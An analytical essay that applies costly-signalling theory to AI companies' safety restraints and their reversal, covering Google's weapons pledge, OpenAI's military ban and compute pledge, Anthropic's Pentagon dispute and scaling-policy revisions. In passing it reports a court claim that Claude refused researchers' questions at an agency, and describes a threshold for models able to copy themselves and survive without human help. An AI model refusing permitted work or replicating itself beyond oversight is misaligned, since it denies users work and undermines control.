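# Withdrawn safety restraints at AI companies and what they still show about sincerity

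## Why would a safety restraint tell outsiders anything, and what counts as reversing it?

In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons. In 2025 it removed the promise from its published principles.

Google is one of several AI companies that have set limits on themselves and later withdrawn them. A limit counts as a restraint if the company adopts it for stated safety or ethical reasons and gives up some business as a result. Some restraints rule out a class of customers or uses, as Google's did. Others are pause commitments, which are promises to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Companies usually put pause commitments in a scaling policy, their published rules on which safeguards they need before they train or release more capable models. A reversal occurs when the company that adopted a restraint removes or weakens it, openly or silently.

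Outsiders have practical reasons to read these acts correctly. A legislator deciding how much to leave to self-regulation wants to know what a company will do when safety and profit pull apart, and so does an engineer choosing an employer. Neither can look it up. A sincere company will bear real costs for safety when the two conflict. An opportunist company adopts a restraint for the benefit of being believed, and drops it when keeping it costs more than dropping it. Both can publish the same blog post about responsible development, word for word. (Two types are a simplification, of course. A real company contains people who disagree about this, and the balance among them shifts.)

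### Costly signals

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, described the same problem in the labour market, where an employer hears the same assurances from productive and unproductive applicants and cannot tell them apart. In his worked example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. A unit of education costs 1 for the less productive worker and 0.5 for the more productive worker, who finds studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain level and 1 to everyone else.

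If the bar is set at 1.5 units of education, the less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to raise their wage by 1, so they don't enrol. The more productive worker spends only 0.75 for the same raise, so they do. The employer can then infer productivity from the diploma, even though education in this model teaches nothing useful on the job. If the bar drops below 1, everybody enrols, and the employer can no longer infer productivity from the diploma, even though it still costs money.

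That last case is relevant to AI companies. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awarded Spence a share of the 2001 economics prize, credited him with showing when signalling works. A costly signal informs observers because an insincere actor would lose more than it gained by sending it, so expense alone is not enough.

The model needs an adjustment before it fits companies, because a restraint can cost a sincere company and an opportunist company the same amount but benefit them differently. Suppose the restraint means forgoing a $100 million contract, and a reputation for safety is worth $60 million to either company through easier hiring and friendlier regulators. The opportunist company would lose $40 million on the restraint, so it declines. The sincere company gains the same reputation, but it also values keeping its AI from guiding missiles for its own sake. If it would pay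 $80 million for that outcome, the restraint is worth $140 million to it, so it goes ahead. Both companies would adopt the restraint if it cost $50 million, and neither would if it cost $150 million.

Few real acts sort companies this cleanly, and so the useful quantity is a matter of degree. The signal value of an act is how far it should move an observer's belief that the company is sincere, and a likelihood ratio measures it:

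signal value = P(act | sincere) / P(act | opportunist)

The likelihood ratio for an act is the probability that a sincere company would do it divided by the probability that an opportunist company would. If an observer judges that a sincere company would turn down a particular military contract six times in ten, and an opportunist company two times in ten, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. An observer who began at even odds should move to 3 to 1, a 75% probability that the company is sincere. A statement on the company's website that safety comes first is much weaker evidence. If 95% of sincere companies and 90% of opportunist ones would publish it, the ratio is about 1.06, and the same observer moves from 50% to roughly 51%.

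Nobody can measure these probabilities, and different observers will estimate them differently. Writing down the ratio is still useful because its denominator is the probability that an opportunist would have adopted the restraint too. People who praise a company for a restraint tend to consider that less often than whether a sincere company would have adopted it.

### Costs paid now and costs paid later

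Spence's students spend money and effort on education before anyone hires them. Many promises require nothing up front, and their makers lose something only if they break them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) uses this difference to explain how governments convince one another. A leader can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which uses up money whatever happens afterwards. A leader can also tie hands, by arranging to suffer later if they fail to follow through. Leaders usually do this by committing in public, so that the people watching will penalise them for backing down. Political scientists call that penalty an audience cost.

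The corresponding terms for AI companies are sunk cost and contingent cost. A sunk cost is one the company has already incurred when it sends the signal and cannot recover by reversing later. A contingent cost is one the company incurs only if it later breaks or withdraws its commitment.

Sunk-cost signals and tying hands separate sincere from insincere senders in different ways. Everyone who sends a sunk-cost signal bears the same cost, so the signal works only if that cost is too high for an opportunist. Tying hands is more selective, because a company that plans to renege has to expect the whole penalty for doing so, while one that fully expects to keep its word expects almost none of it. In theory this makes tying hands the better instrument, and leaders in Fearon's models do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs. But tying hands works only if the penalty is real. A head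 of government faces voters, whereas an AI company faces employees who might resign, customers who might switch, journalists and a few regulators, none of whom has to do anything.

Actual restraints at the extremes are fairly easy to sort by this distinction. A company that turns down a contract loses the revenue, and changing its policy three years later does not bring it back. The same holds for a delayed release. In a June 2026 passage that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, the policy analyst Dean W. Ball explained that developers recoup a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period. Ball was complaining about government limits on access to new models, but a company that holds a model back by choice loses revenue in the same way.

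At the other end, a company that publishes a promise about future models gives up almost nothing on the day of publication, because those models do not exist yet. That changes only at the promise's binding moment, when keeping the restraint first requires giving up something the company wants. Until then, the sincere company and the opportunist company behave identically, and only the prospect of a later audience cost could have deterred the opportunist from making the promise.

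Most cases mix the two. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) makes the same point about foreign policy, where mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands. It also adds a category that matters for AI companies, installment costs, which are fixed costs that the sender will pay in the future. If the United States announces a nuclear base in an allied country, the announcement sinks no costs, but the later construction and years of upkeep do. Some installments are irrevocable, but if the sender is free to stop paying, Quek notes that the signal may need a separate penalty behind it to be credible.

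According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, in August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training on its newest models for two weeks, put its largest training run on hold, and added a monitoring system that raises the computing cost of the work it covers by about 20%. OpenAI can't recover the two weeks of training time, but the monitoring is an ongoing expense that it can end by switching the system off.

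Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible model for handling later safety concerns. Axios cautioned that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will take enough time before their next releases. Toner's reading seems partly right, since the company gave something up by pausing. But the pause also came after a security breach, when an opportunist company would have had its own reasons to be seen slowing down. That raises the denominator of the ratio, the probability that such a company would pause.

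### Where the theory strains

In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders do not bluff. Those who would back down when tested do not create costs for themselves as a signal in the first place. AI companies have backed down repeatedly, so at least one of the models' assumptions does not hold for them.

A company may have reversed a restraint because the audience cost was small all along and it knew this, or because the company changed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and it describes two problems that also apply fairly well to companies. The type shift problem is that signalling models treat the sender's motives as fixed, but the people in charge get replaced or change their minds, so a signal that was honest when sent can be a poor guide five years later.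 The power shift problem is that a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial once the prize has grown. A company with modest sales that promises to pause, and later finds that a pause would cost it billions, is in roughly this position.

Patell and Guest also argue that sunk costs fail altogether in their setting. An aggressive state gains more from being believed than a restrained one does, because it gains time to become dominant, so it will accept any loss that a restrained state would accept. In the example of the $100 million contract above, the reputation is worth more to the opportunist than to the sincere company, and possibly more than the contract. It is less clear how far this applies to AI companies. The argument depends on a prize so large that no ordinary loss deters anyone, and a company deciding whether to give up a government contract or a quarter's revenue is not usually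 weighing it against a prize like that. It might be, though, if it believes it is racing toward a technology that will dominate the world economy.

There is also a gap between what a signal is worth and what people make of it. Quek ran experiments on how signals of each kind affect perceived credibility. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs all showed the same kink: a cheap signal earned no more belief than a free one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. The exception was what he calls reducible costs, which the sender pays up front and can win back by following through. These improved credibility even when they were low. AI companies have mostly not offered anything of the kind. (It would look something like a deposit that the company forfeits if it withdraws its policy.)

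### The CSET study of AI companies

The best-known attempt to apply this theory to AI developers is *Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Toner co-wrote it while sitting on OpenAI's board. The study gives AI examples of Quek's four mechanisms. Public commitments to model testing and evaluation tie hands, and large investments in testing facilities sink costs. Continuing verification of AI systems is an installment cost, and investment in more interpretable models is a reducible cost.

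CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that carry a cost for the sender "if they back down". This definition describes contingent costs but does not really cover sunk or installment costs, which the sender bears either way, even though the study lists both. The slip matters especially for reversals, because only a contingent cost depends on observers still caring when the company changes its mind.

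One of the study's three case studies compares two acts by companies that release large language models. OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4, describing the model's risks and the company's tests. CSET thought this a poor signal of commitment to safety, because the earlier release of ChatGPT had set off a rush among competitors and overshadowed it. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a comparable product. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, CSET took the delay as proof that Anthropic was willing to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". It classed the lost revenue as an installment cost. The label makes little difference once the delay is over, because Anthropic can't recover that revenue.

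The delay is probably some evidence of sincerity, but weaker evidence than later revenue figures suggest. Its strength depends on how much Anthropic expected to lose by waiting, and before ChatGPT hardly anyone knew that a chatbot would sell. If Anthropic expected little from an early launch, an opportunistic company with the same expectations might have delayed too. Outsiders have only the word of Anthropic's leaders for what they believed in 2022.

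The Decoder, relaying a New Yorker account by Charles Duhigg, reports that Toner and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, clashed over the study's criticism of OpenAI, and that Altman then allegedly tried to get her off the board. Altman reportedly conceded that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. Whether or not he did, chief executives do not usually fight over a think-tank report unless outside judgements of their company's safety matter to them. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that AI companies face some audience costs, but it does not show whether those costs are large enough to make a company keep a promise. CSET cautions in its *Summary of Decoding Intentions* that commercial actors may conceive of the costs differently from governments.

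### Five ways for a restraint to fail

Critics often mean different things when they say a company "broke its promise", and what an observer should conclude depends on which one they mean. Suppose a company has published a policy that it will release no new model until outside testers have examined it.

- Breach: the rule stands and the company breaks it. It releases a model that no outsider has tested, while the policy remains on its website.
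- Withdrawal: the company removes the rule. Google's deletion of its weapons promise belongs here.
- Dilution: the company rewords the rule so that it demands less. "Until outside testers have examined it" becomes "with outside testing where practicable". Several changes to scaling policies have taken this form.
- Lapse: the company does not carry out a pledge. Say it had also promised to fund an independent testing laboratory; the money never arrives, and nobody announces that it won't.
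- Use of an escape clause: the company relaxes the commitment under conditions that it wrote down in advance. The original policy allowed a release without outside tests if a competitor had already released an equally capable model, a competitor does so, and the company goes ahead.

Withdrawing or diluting a restraint reverses it, and letting one lapse usually amounts to reversing it without saying so. A breach leaves the restraint formally in place, so the company can still apologise and return to it, which would make no sense after a withdrawal. A company that uses an escape clause is still doing what it said it would do. An observer who feels cheated by this should mostly revise their view of the original promise, which was weaker from the start than its headline suggested.

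The five also differ in how easy they are to notice, which matters because a reversal carries an audience cost only if an audience notices it. A withdrawal leaves a visible gap in a public document. Spotting dilution requires a careful comparison of the old and new versions. A breach may stay hidden if only the company knows what tests it ran. A lapse is perhaps the hardest to pin down, because a pledge may go unkept for a long time without failing on any particular day.

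### The 20% compute pledge

The standard example of a lapse is OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, under its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It pledged to use a fifth of the compute it had secured by then on the problem, spread over four years. Compute, the use of specialised chips, is the resource AI companies are shortest of, so this looked like a serious sacrifice. In Quek's terms, though, OpenAI had announced the base but not built it, because it had used none of the compute yet and could stop the installments whenever it liked.

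Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team of about 25. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team relied on the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budget rounds.

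Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or equity. Five said the trouble got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever had taken part, while one said it had been there from the start. But Leike made the central complaint publicly after he resigned, writing that the team had at times been "struggling for compute".

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. In a letter to US senators that summer, it said the pledge had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team, and that it continued to uphold it. Many people who had followed the announcement found this hard to believe, because OpenAI had announced the team and the 20% of compute together. The original wording gives OpenAI some support. The company assigned the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligent systems, described the new team as its main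 research bet, and said other teams would contribute.

There is good evidence that the Superalignment team did not get 20% of the compute. It is plausible that OpenAI as a whole also used less than 20% on the problem, since it was turning down requests from the team it had set up to work on it. But Kahn's reporting does not establish this, and outsiders cannot check without accounts of where the compute went.

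Outsiders could not have checked at the time whether OpenAI was keeping its pledge, either. One of Kahn's sources said that even the team never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate the figure. It could have been 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three with most of it in the last. Under the second schedule, OpenAI could have given the project little until 2026 and still been on track. The pledge earned OpenAI credit as soon as it was announced, but its four-year term ends in July 2027, more than three years after the team ceased to exist.

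## What happened to the companies' limits on military use?

Outsiders can check a limit on military work more easily than a pledge of compute. The company publishes the limit as a rule about customers or uses, and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, leaves a record of contracts and lawsuits. Google withdrew its promise not to build weapons, and OpenAI weakened a ban on military use. Anthropic has kept two limits and lost the department's business as a result, though it had relaxed others earlier.

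### Google's promise not to build weapons

Google made its promise after its staff protested against a military contract. In September 2017 the company won work through a Virginia contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to label objects in drone footage so that analysts could pick out targets. Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed Google's involvement in March 2018. Firstpost reported that more than 4,600 employees signed a petition against the contract and at least 13 resigned. On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

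That same month Google published its AI Principles. Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue" it listed four things: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies mainly meant to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose violates international law and human rights. Google made an exception to the first if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, but made none to the other three. The principles still allowed defence work, and Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

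The promise cost Google potential revenue. Executives had told staff that Maven was worth only $9 million, but according to The Intercept (2018), the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. In October 2018, Google also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* (Detrick, 2018) reported that the company cited its new principles.

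JEDI was the larger contract, but giving it up was probably the smaller sacrifice. In a statement reproduced in Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*, Google gave a second reason for withdrawing, that parts of the contract lay outside its government certifications. It added that it would have bid for portions of the work if the Pentagon had allowed several vendors. Amazon and Microsoft held higher security clearances, and NDTV reported that Pentagon officials widely saw Amazon as the front-runner. If Google had a one-in-ten chance of winning, which is a guess and may be generous, the expected revenue it gave up would average about $100 million a year over the contract's ten years, less than half of what it hoped to earn from Maven. Microsoft won the contract in 2019. When the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 and planned a replacement, Google said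 it looked forward to discussing the new contract with officials, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DoD ends $10 billion deal with Microsoft for new cloud contract*.

Google's decision to drop the Maven contract should also count for less as evidence of sincerity, because by June 2018 Google was losing staff over it. An opportunist company might well have dropped the contract for that reason alone, which moves the likelihood ratio toward 1. Google also didn't leave the project entirely. In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained, the executive Kent Walker wrote that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. He did not say what Google would earn from this.

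The list stayed up for about six years and eight months. During that time AI turned from a research field into a product with billions of users, and other AI companies began selling to the military. Politics also changed. Fortune reported in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) that the reversal came weeks after President Trump's inauguration, which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended, and that Trump had quickly rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety practices. Pichai had introduced the 2018 principles himself, so new leadership at Google cannot explain the reversal, although a change of mind could.

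On 4 February 2025, the Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, that the company was updating its principles to focus on bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. They did not mention that Google had removed the list of excluded applications. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025), a Bloomberg report, established the removal from screenshots of the old page. When reporters asked about it, a spokesperson sent them the blog post. Google did add a note about the update to its 2018 announcement, as Gizmodo reported, and left the old text online underneath.

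Hassabis and Manyika gave as their reasons that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and international bodies had published common standards, and that countries were competing to lead in AI. "We believe democracies should lead in AI development," they wrote, adding that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security.

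This is a coherent argument for working with the Pentagon but a poor one for deleting the surveillance entry, which excluded only surveillance that violated international norms. The post also promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, so part of the old list survived in softer form. The larger change was that from 2025 Google would weigh benefits against risks for everything, whereas in 2018 it had done so under only one of the four entries and ruled out the other three categories.

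Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that Google would now probably work on technology that can kill people. EPIC, a US privacy group, called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). "Broken" is slightly inaccurate, since no one has shown that Google secretly built weapons while the list was in effect.

In April 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI models on classified tasks for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, which relayed reporting by The Information. Under the contract, the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said that such wording marks a use as unwelcome but does not make it a breach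 of contract. Google also has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. A Google spokesperson called the deal an extension of a November 2025 agreement and said the company still opposed both uses.

The 2018 list, as written, might not have blocked this contract, because Google could argue that the main purpose of a general-purpose model is not to injure anyone. But Google could hardly have shown that it was keeping the promise. More than 600 employees made roughly this point in an open letter to Pichai on the day of the signing, arguing that Google's own representatives cannot know how the military uses the technology in classified work.

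The letter did not stop the deal. A staff revolt in 2018 had ended a contract and led to a published list of exclusions, but a smaller revolt eight years later achieved neither. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director left in June over the Pentagon contracts, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) described the departure of two researchers by October. Either Google's employees had become less able to make military work difficult for the company, as they had in 2018, or the contracts had become valuable enough to outweigh that difficulty.

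### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

OpenAI's restraint was broader than Google's and much less visible. Its usage policies, which customers must follow, banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI created the policies page on 15 February 2023 by merging two earlier policies, according to the changelog in its *Usage Policies* (2025). It removed the military ban from the page less than eleven months later, though the ban may have been older than the page.

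There is no public sign that OpenAI lost anything because of the ban. In 2023 The Intercept asked whether the company would enforce it against the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, and OpenAI would not say. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reported that US military personnel already seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, was reselling OpenAI's tools. OpenAI may have privately turned military customers away, but it has not publicly claimed to have done so.

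Meanwhile, military demand for language models was growing. Pentagon officials spent 2023 discussing possible uses for them, and OpenAI had begun work on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency.

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote the page. It kept a ban on using its services to "develop or use weapons" but removed the words "military and warfare". In the changelog, OpenAI described the new version as "clearer" and said it offered more guidance on particular services, but didn't mention the military. The Intercept found the deletion within days.

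OpenAI gave two explanations that don't fit together very well. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, first said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others". In a later email, he said some national security uses fitted the company's mission, and mentioned the DARPA project. OpenAI also said, in a statement carried by Verdict, that it had been unclear whether the old policy would have counted such beneficial uses as "military".

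The second explanation is more candid and has some force. A ban on "military" use might cover securing open-source software, which few people would object to. But OpenAI could have resolved that ambiguity with an exception for defensive cybersecurity. Instead, it removed the whole category, which also allowed some uses that the ban had clearly covered. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the new wording left OpenAI free to support operational infrastructure, as long as it did not develop weapons in the narrow sense. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to legality.

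OpenAI weakened its limits on military use but did not withdraw them completely, because it kept the clause on weapons. But Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* reported that the company was already working with DARPA when the change came to light. If the old ban covered that project, OpenAI started work that its own policy prohibited and changed the policy afterwards.

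OpenAI later made larger defence deals. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defence against drones. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. By October 2025 its usage policies treated national security as one of several sensitive areas, alongside medicine and housing, in which customers may not automate high-stakes decisions without human review. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work. According to The Decoder, the company says it kept full control of its "safety stack", the technical safeguards around its models. If that is right, OpenAI conceded less than Google did two months later, but outsiders cannot check how the safeguards work on a classified network.

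Meta's policy change in November 2024 barely qualifies as one of these cases. The company had forbidden military use in its terms for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download. Meta itself then announced an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors. The ban had probably required Meta to give up very little, because it gave the models away and could not see how people used their copies. Observers had little reason to raise their opinion of Meta when it adopted the ban, so they have little to revise now that it has made an exception.

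### Anthropic's refusal in February 2026

The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's Claude models in classified systems before their contract dispute began. Al Jazeera reported that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In the dispute, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of people inside the United States.

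The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to cancel its contracts, label it a supply chain risk, or compel it under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Anthropic refused.

On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The government normally uses the label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. It allows the Pentagon to stop contractors from using a company's products in their work for the department, so the company can lose business well beyond its own contracts. Anthropic, which is suing the government, estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a summary of Reuters and Al Jazeera reports in the Romanian newspaper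 Adevărul.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that a supplier is a risk if weapons developers cannot use its product for what the department needs. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the interview. Michael also said Anthropic's terms exclude battlefield management and weapons development, which would make the restrictions wider than the two limits in the public dispute. In court, the government argued that lives might be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

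The courts have split over the designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one and barred the department from enforcing it, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one.

The appeals court applied a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and did not require hostile intent by Anthropic. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a violation of its terms. The dissenting judge thought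 this law also required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals.

The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for speaking out. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the D.C. Circuit majority found that the order followed from the company's refusal to accept a contract term and had nothing to do with its advocacy. The majority's account supports Anthropic's sincerity more than Lin's does, because it ties the order directly to the restraint.

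On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now the second designation stands. When asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon uses Claude at all, Michael said it did not do so for war or supply chain activities.

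### Had Anthropic's own position loosened?

Critics of Anthropic reasonably object that it had already moved a long way toward military work before it refused to go further. In June 2024 the company announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. That November it began supplying Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, grouped Anthropic with OpenAI, Google and xAI, using contract records that The Intercept sued to obtain.

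Anthropic responds that it never opposed military work as such. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that he believed in using AI to defend the United States and other democracies, and that the company had sought out this work. He described its two limits as narrow. One covers mass domestic surveillance, which he considered incompatible with democratic values, and the other covers weapons that operate without human involvement, which he thought current models were not reliable enough to run.

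This answer deals with the charge of hypocrisy better than with the charge that Anthropic loosened its rules. A company can support national defence and still refuse two uses of AI. But the 2024 exceptions relaxed Anthropic's rules for some government customers, and that counts as dilution even though the company announced it openly. Amodei's reasoning would also allow Anthropic to drop the weapons limit if models became reliable enough, and outsiders would have trouble checking whether it had done so because of reliability or revenue.

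An opportunistic company might also have had reasons to refuse, so the refusal alone does not prove sincerity. More than 900 Google employees publicly urged their employer to support Anthropic's limits, so the stance plausibly helped Anthropic recruit in a field where companies compete for researchers. Anthropic may also have expected a quick settlement or a clear win in court. Despite the dispute, it still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026.

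Still, the company knew the main threats before it refused. Competitors were willing to accept terms that it would not, so the Pentagon could replace it. It has also accepted the resulting losses for almost nine months, though it could have offered to accept the disputed term at any point. This conduct probably warrants a likelihood ratio well above 1, and well above the ratio for anything Google or OpenAI did in this area. The ratio is hard to estimate because nobody outside the company knows how large a loss it expected in February.

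### Comparing the cases

| | Google's weapons pledge | OpenAI's military ban | Anthropic's two limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | June 2018 to February 2025 | Until January 2024 | Still in force in November 2026 |
| Sunk cost | Future Maven work and a small chance at JEDI | None known | Cancelled contracts and other lost business |
| Binding moment | Partly reached in 2018; Google removed the pledge before its 2026 classified contract | Probably the DARPA project | The February 2026 deadline |
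| How outsiders learned of a change | Google announced an "update"; reporters found the deletion | Reporters found the deletion | No change to these two; Anthropic announced its 2024 exceptions to other rules |

Google took modest losses over its limits on military use, and those losses are still some evidence of what the company was like in 2018. OpenAI has no comparable losses to point to, so once it dropped its ban, there was hardly any evidence left that it had been sincere.

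Neither company told readers which words it had taken out. This did little to hide the changes, since reporters spotted both within about a week, but it is weakly informative. A company that expected nobody to mind would have had less reason to describe a deletion as an update or a clarification. (Corporate announcements are often vague out of habit, so it would be a mistake to read much more into it.)

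Anthropic's limits also have not faced the same test as Google's. Google's pledge stood for more than six years, whereas Anthropic's limits have been under open pressure for less than one. Google's pledge was also broader, ruling out weapons altogether, while Anthropic was refusing to allow domestic surveillance and weapons that act without human involvement. A narrow limit blocks fewer contracts and so costs less revenue in most years, which may be part of the reason Anthropic still had one to defend in 2026.

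## How have companies weakened their scaling policies?

Three days before the Pentagon's deadline in February 2026, Anthropic gave up a different restraint when it adopted a new scaling policy without its earlier general promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their policies more flexible in 2025.

A scaling policy has three parts. The first is a capability threshold, which describes something dangerous a model might be able to do, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The second is the safeguard the company must have ready once a model crosses the threshold, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers or security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The third is what the company does if the safeguard is missing, which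 can include a pause commitment.

A company can weaken its scaling policy by raising the threshold, requiring weaker safeguards, or softening the consequence. The first two changes are harder to notice because they leave the promise to pause worded the same but make it less likely to apply.

### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. A chess program would be ASL-1. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2 and reserved ASL-3 for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.

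Under its scaling policy, Anthropic would pause training, delay release, or both if its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to protect them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Anthropic also promised to define each level before it was needed. It would write the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, so that it would always know how to recognise the next level. When judging how much risk a model added, it would not count other companies' language models as part of the baseline, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom".

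The one exception let Anthropic loosen the restrictions, after consulting governments, in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a rogue state were building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The exception was narrow, and an ordinary commercial rival would not have triggered it.

These commitments placed little burden on Anthropic in September 2023. The company noted that they did not alter current uses of its models beyond safety practices it already followed. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, so nearly all of the burden depended on future developments.

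### The 2024 revision

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 15 October 2024, kept the pause commitment and spelled out how it would work. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, executives could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If no such measures existed, the company would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also stop training any model at least as capable. Anthropic said these stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

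Several other changes loosened the rules, most of them listed in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the 2023 rules, a model that could replicate on its own would have automatically triggered ASL-3, but now it would trigger more testing. The company raised the maximum interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, and it dropped the requirement to leave a sixfold margin between the models it tested and the danger point. But it also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

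Anthropic published a review of its own compliance alongside the new version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Outsiders could not have discovered either failing, so the admission counts in the company's favour. Anthropic responded to the late tests by doubling the interval between rounds. A three-day delay hardly required that, but Anthropic also did it because frequent testing was taking up time that teams could have used to improve the tests.

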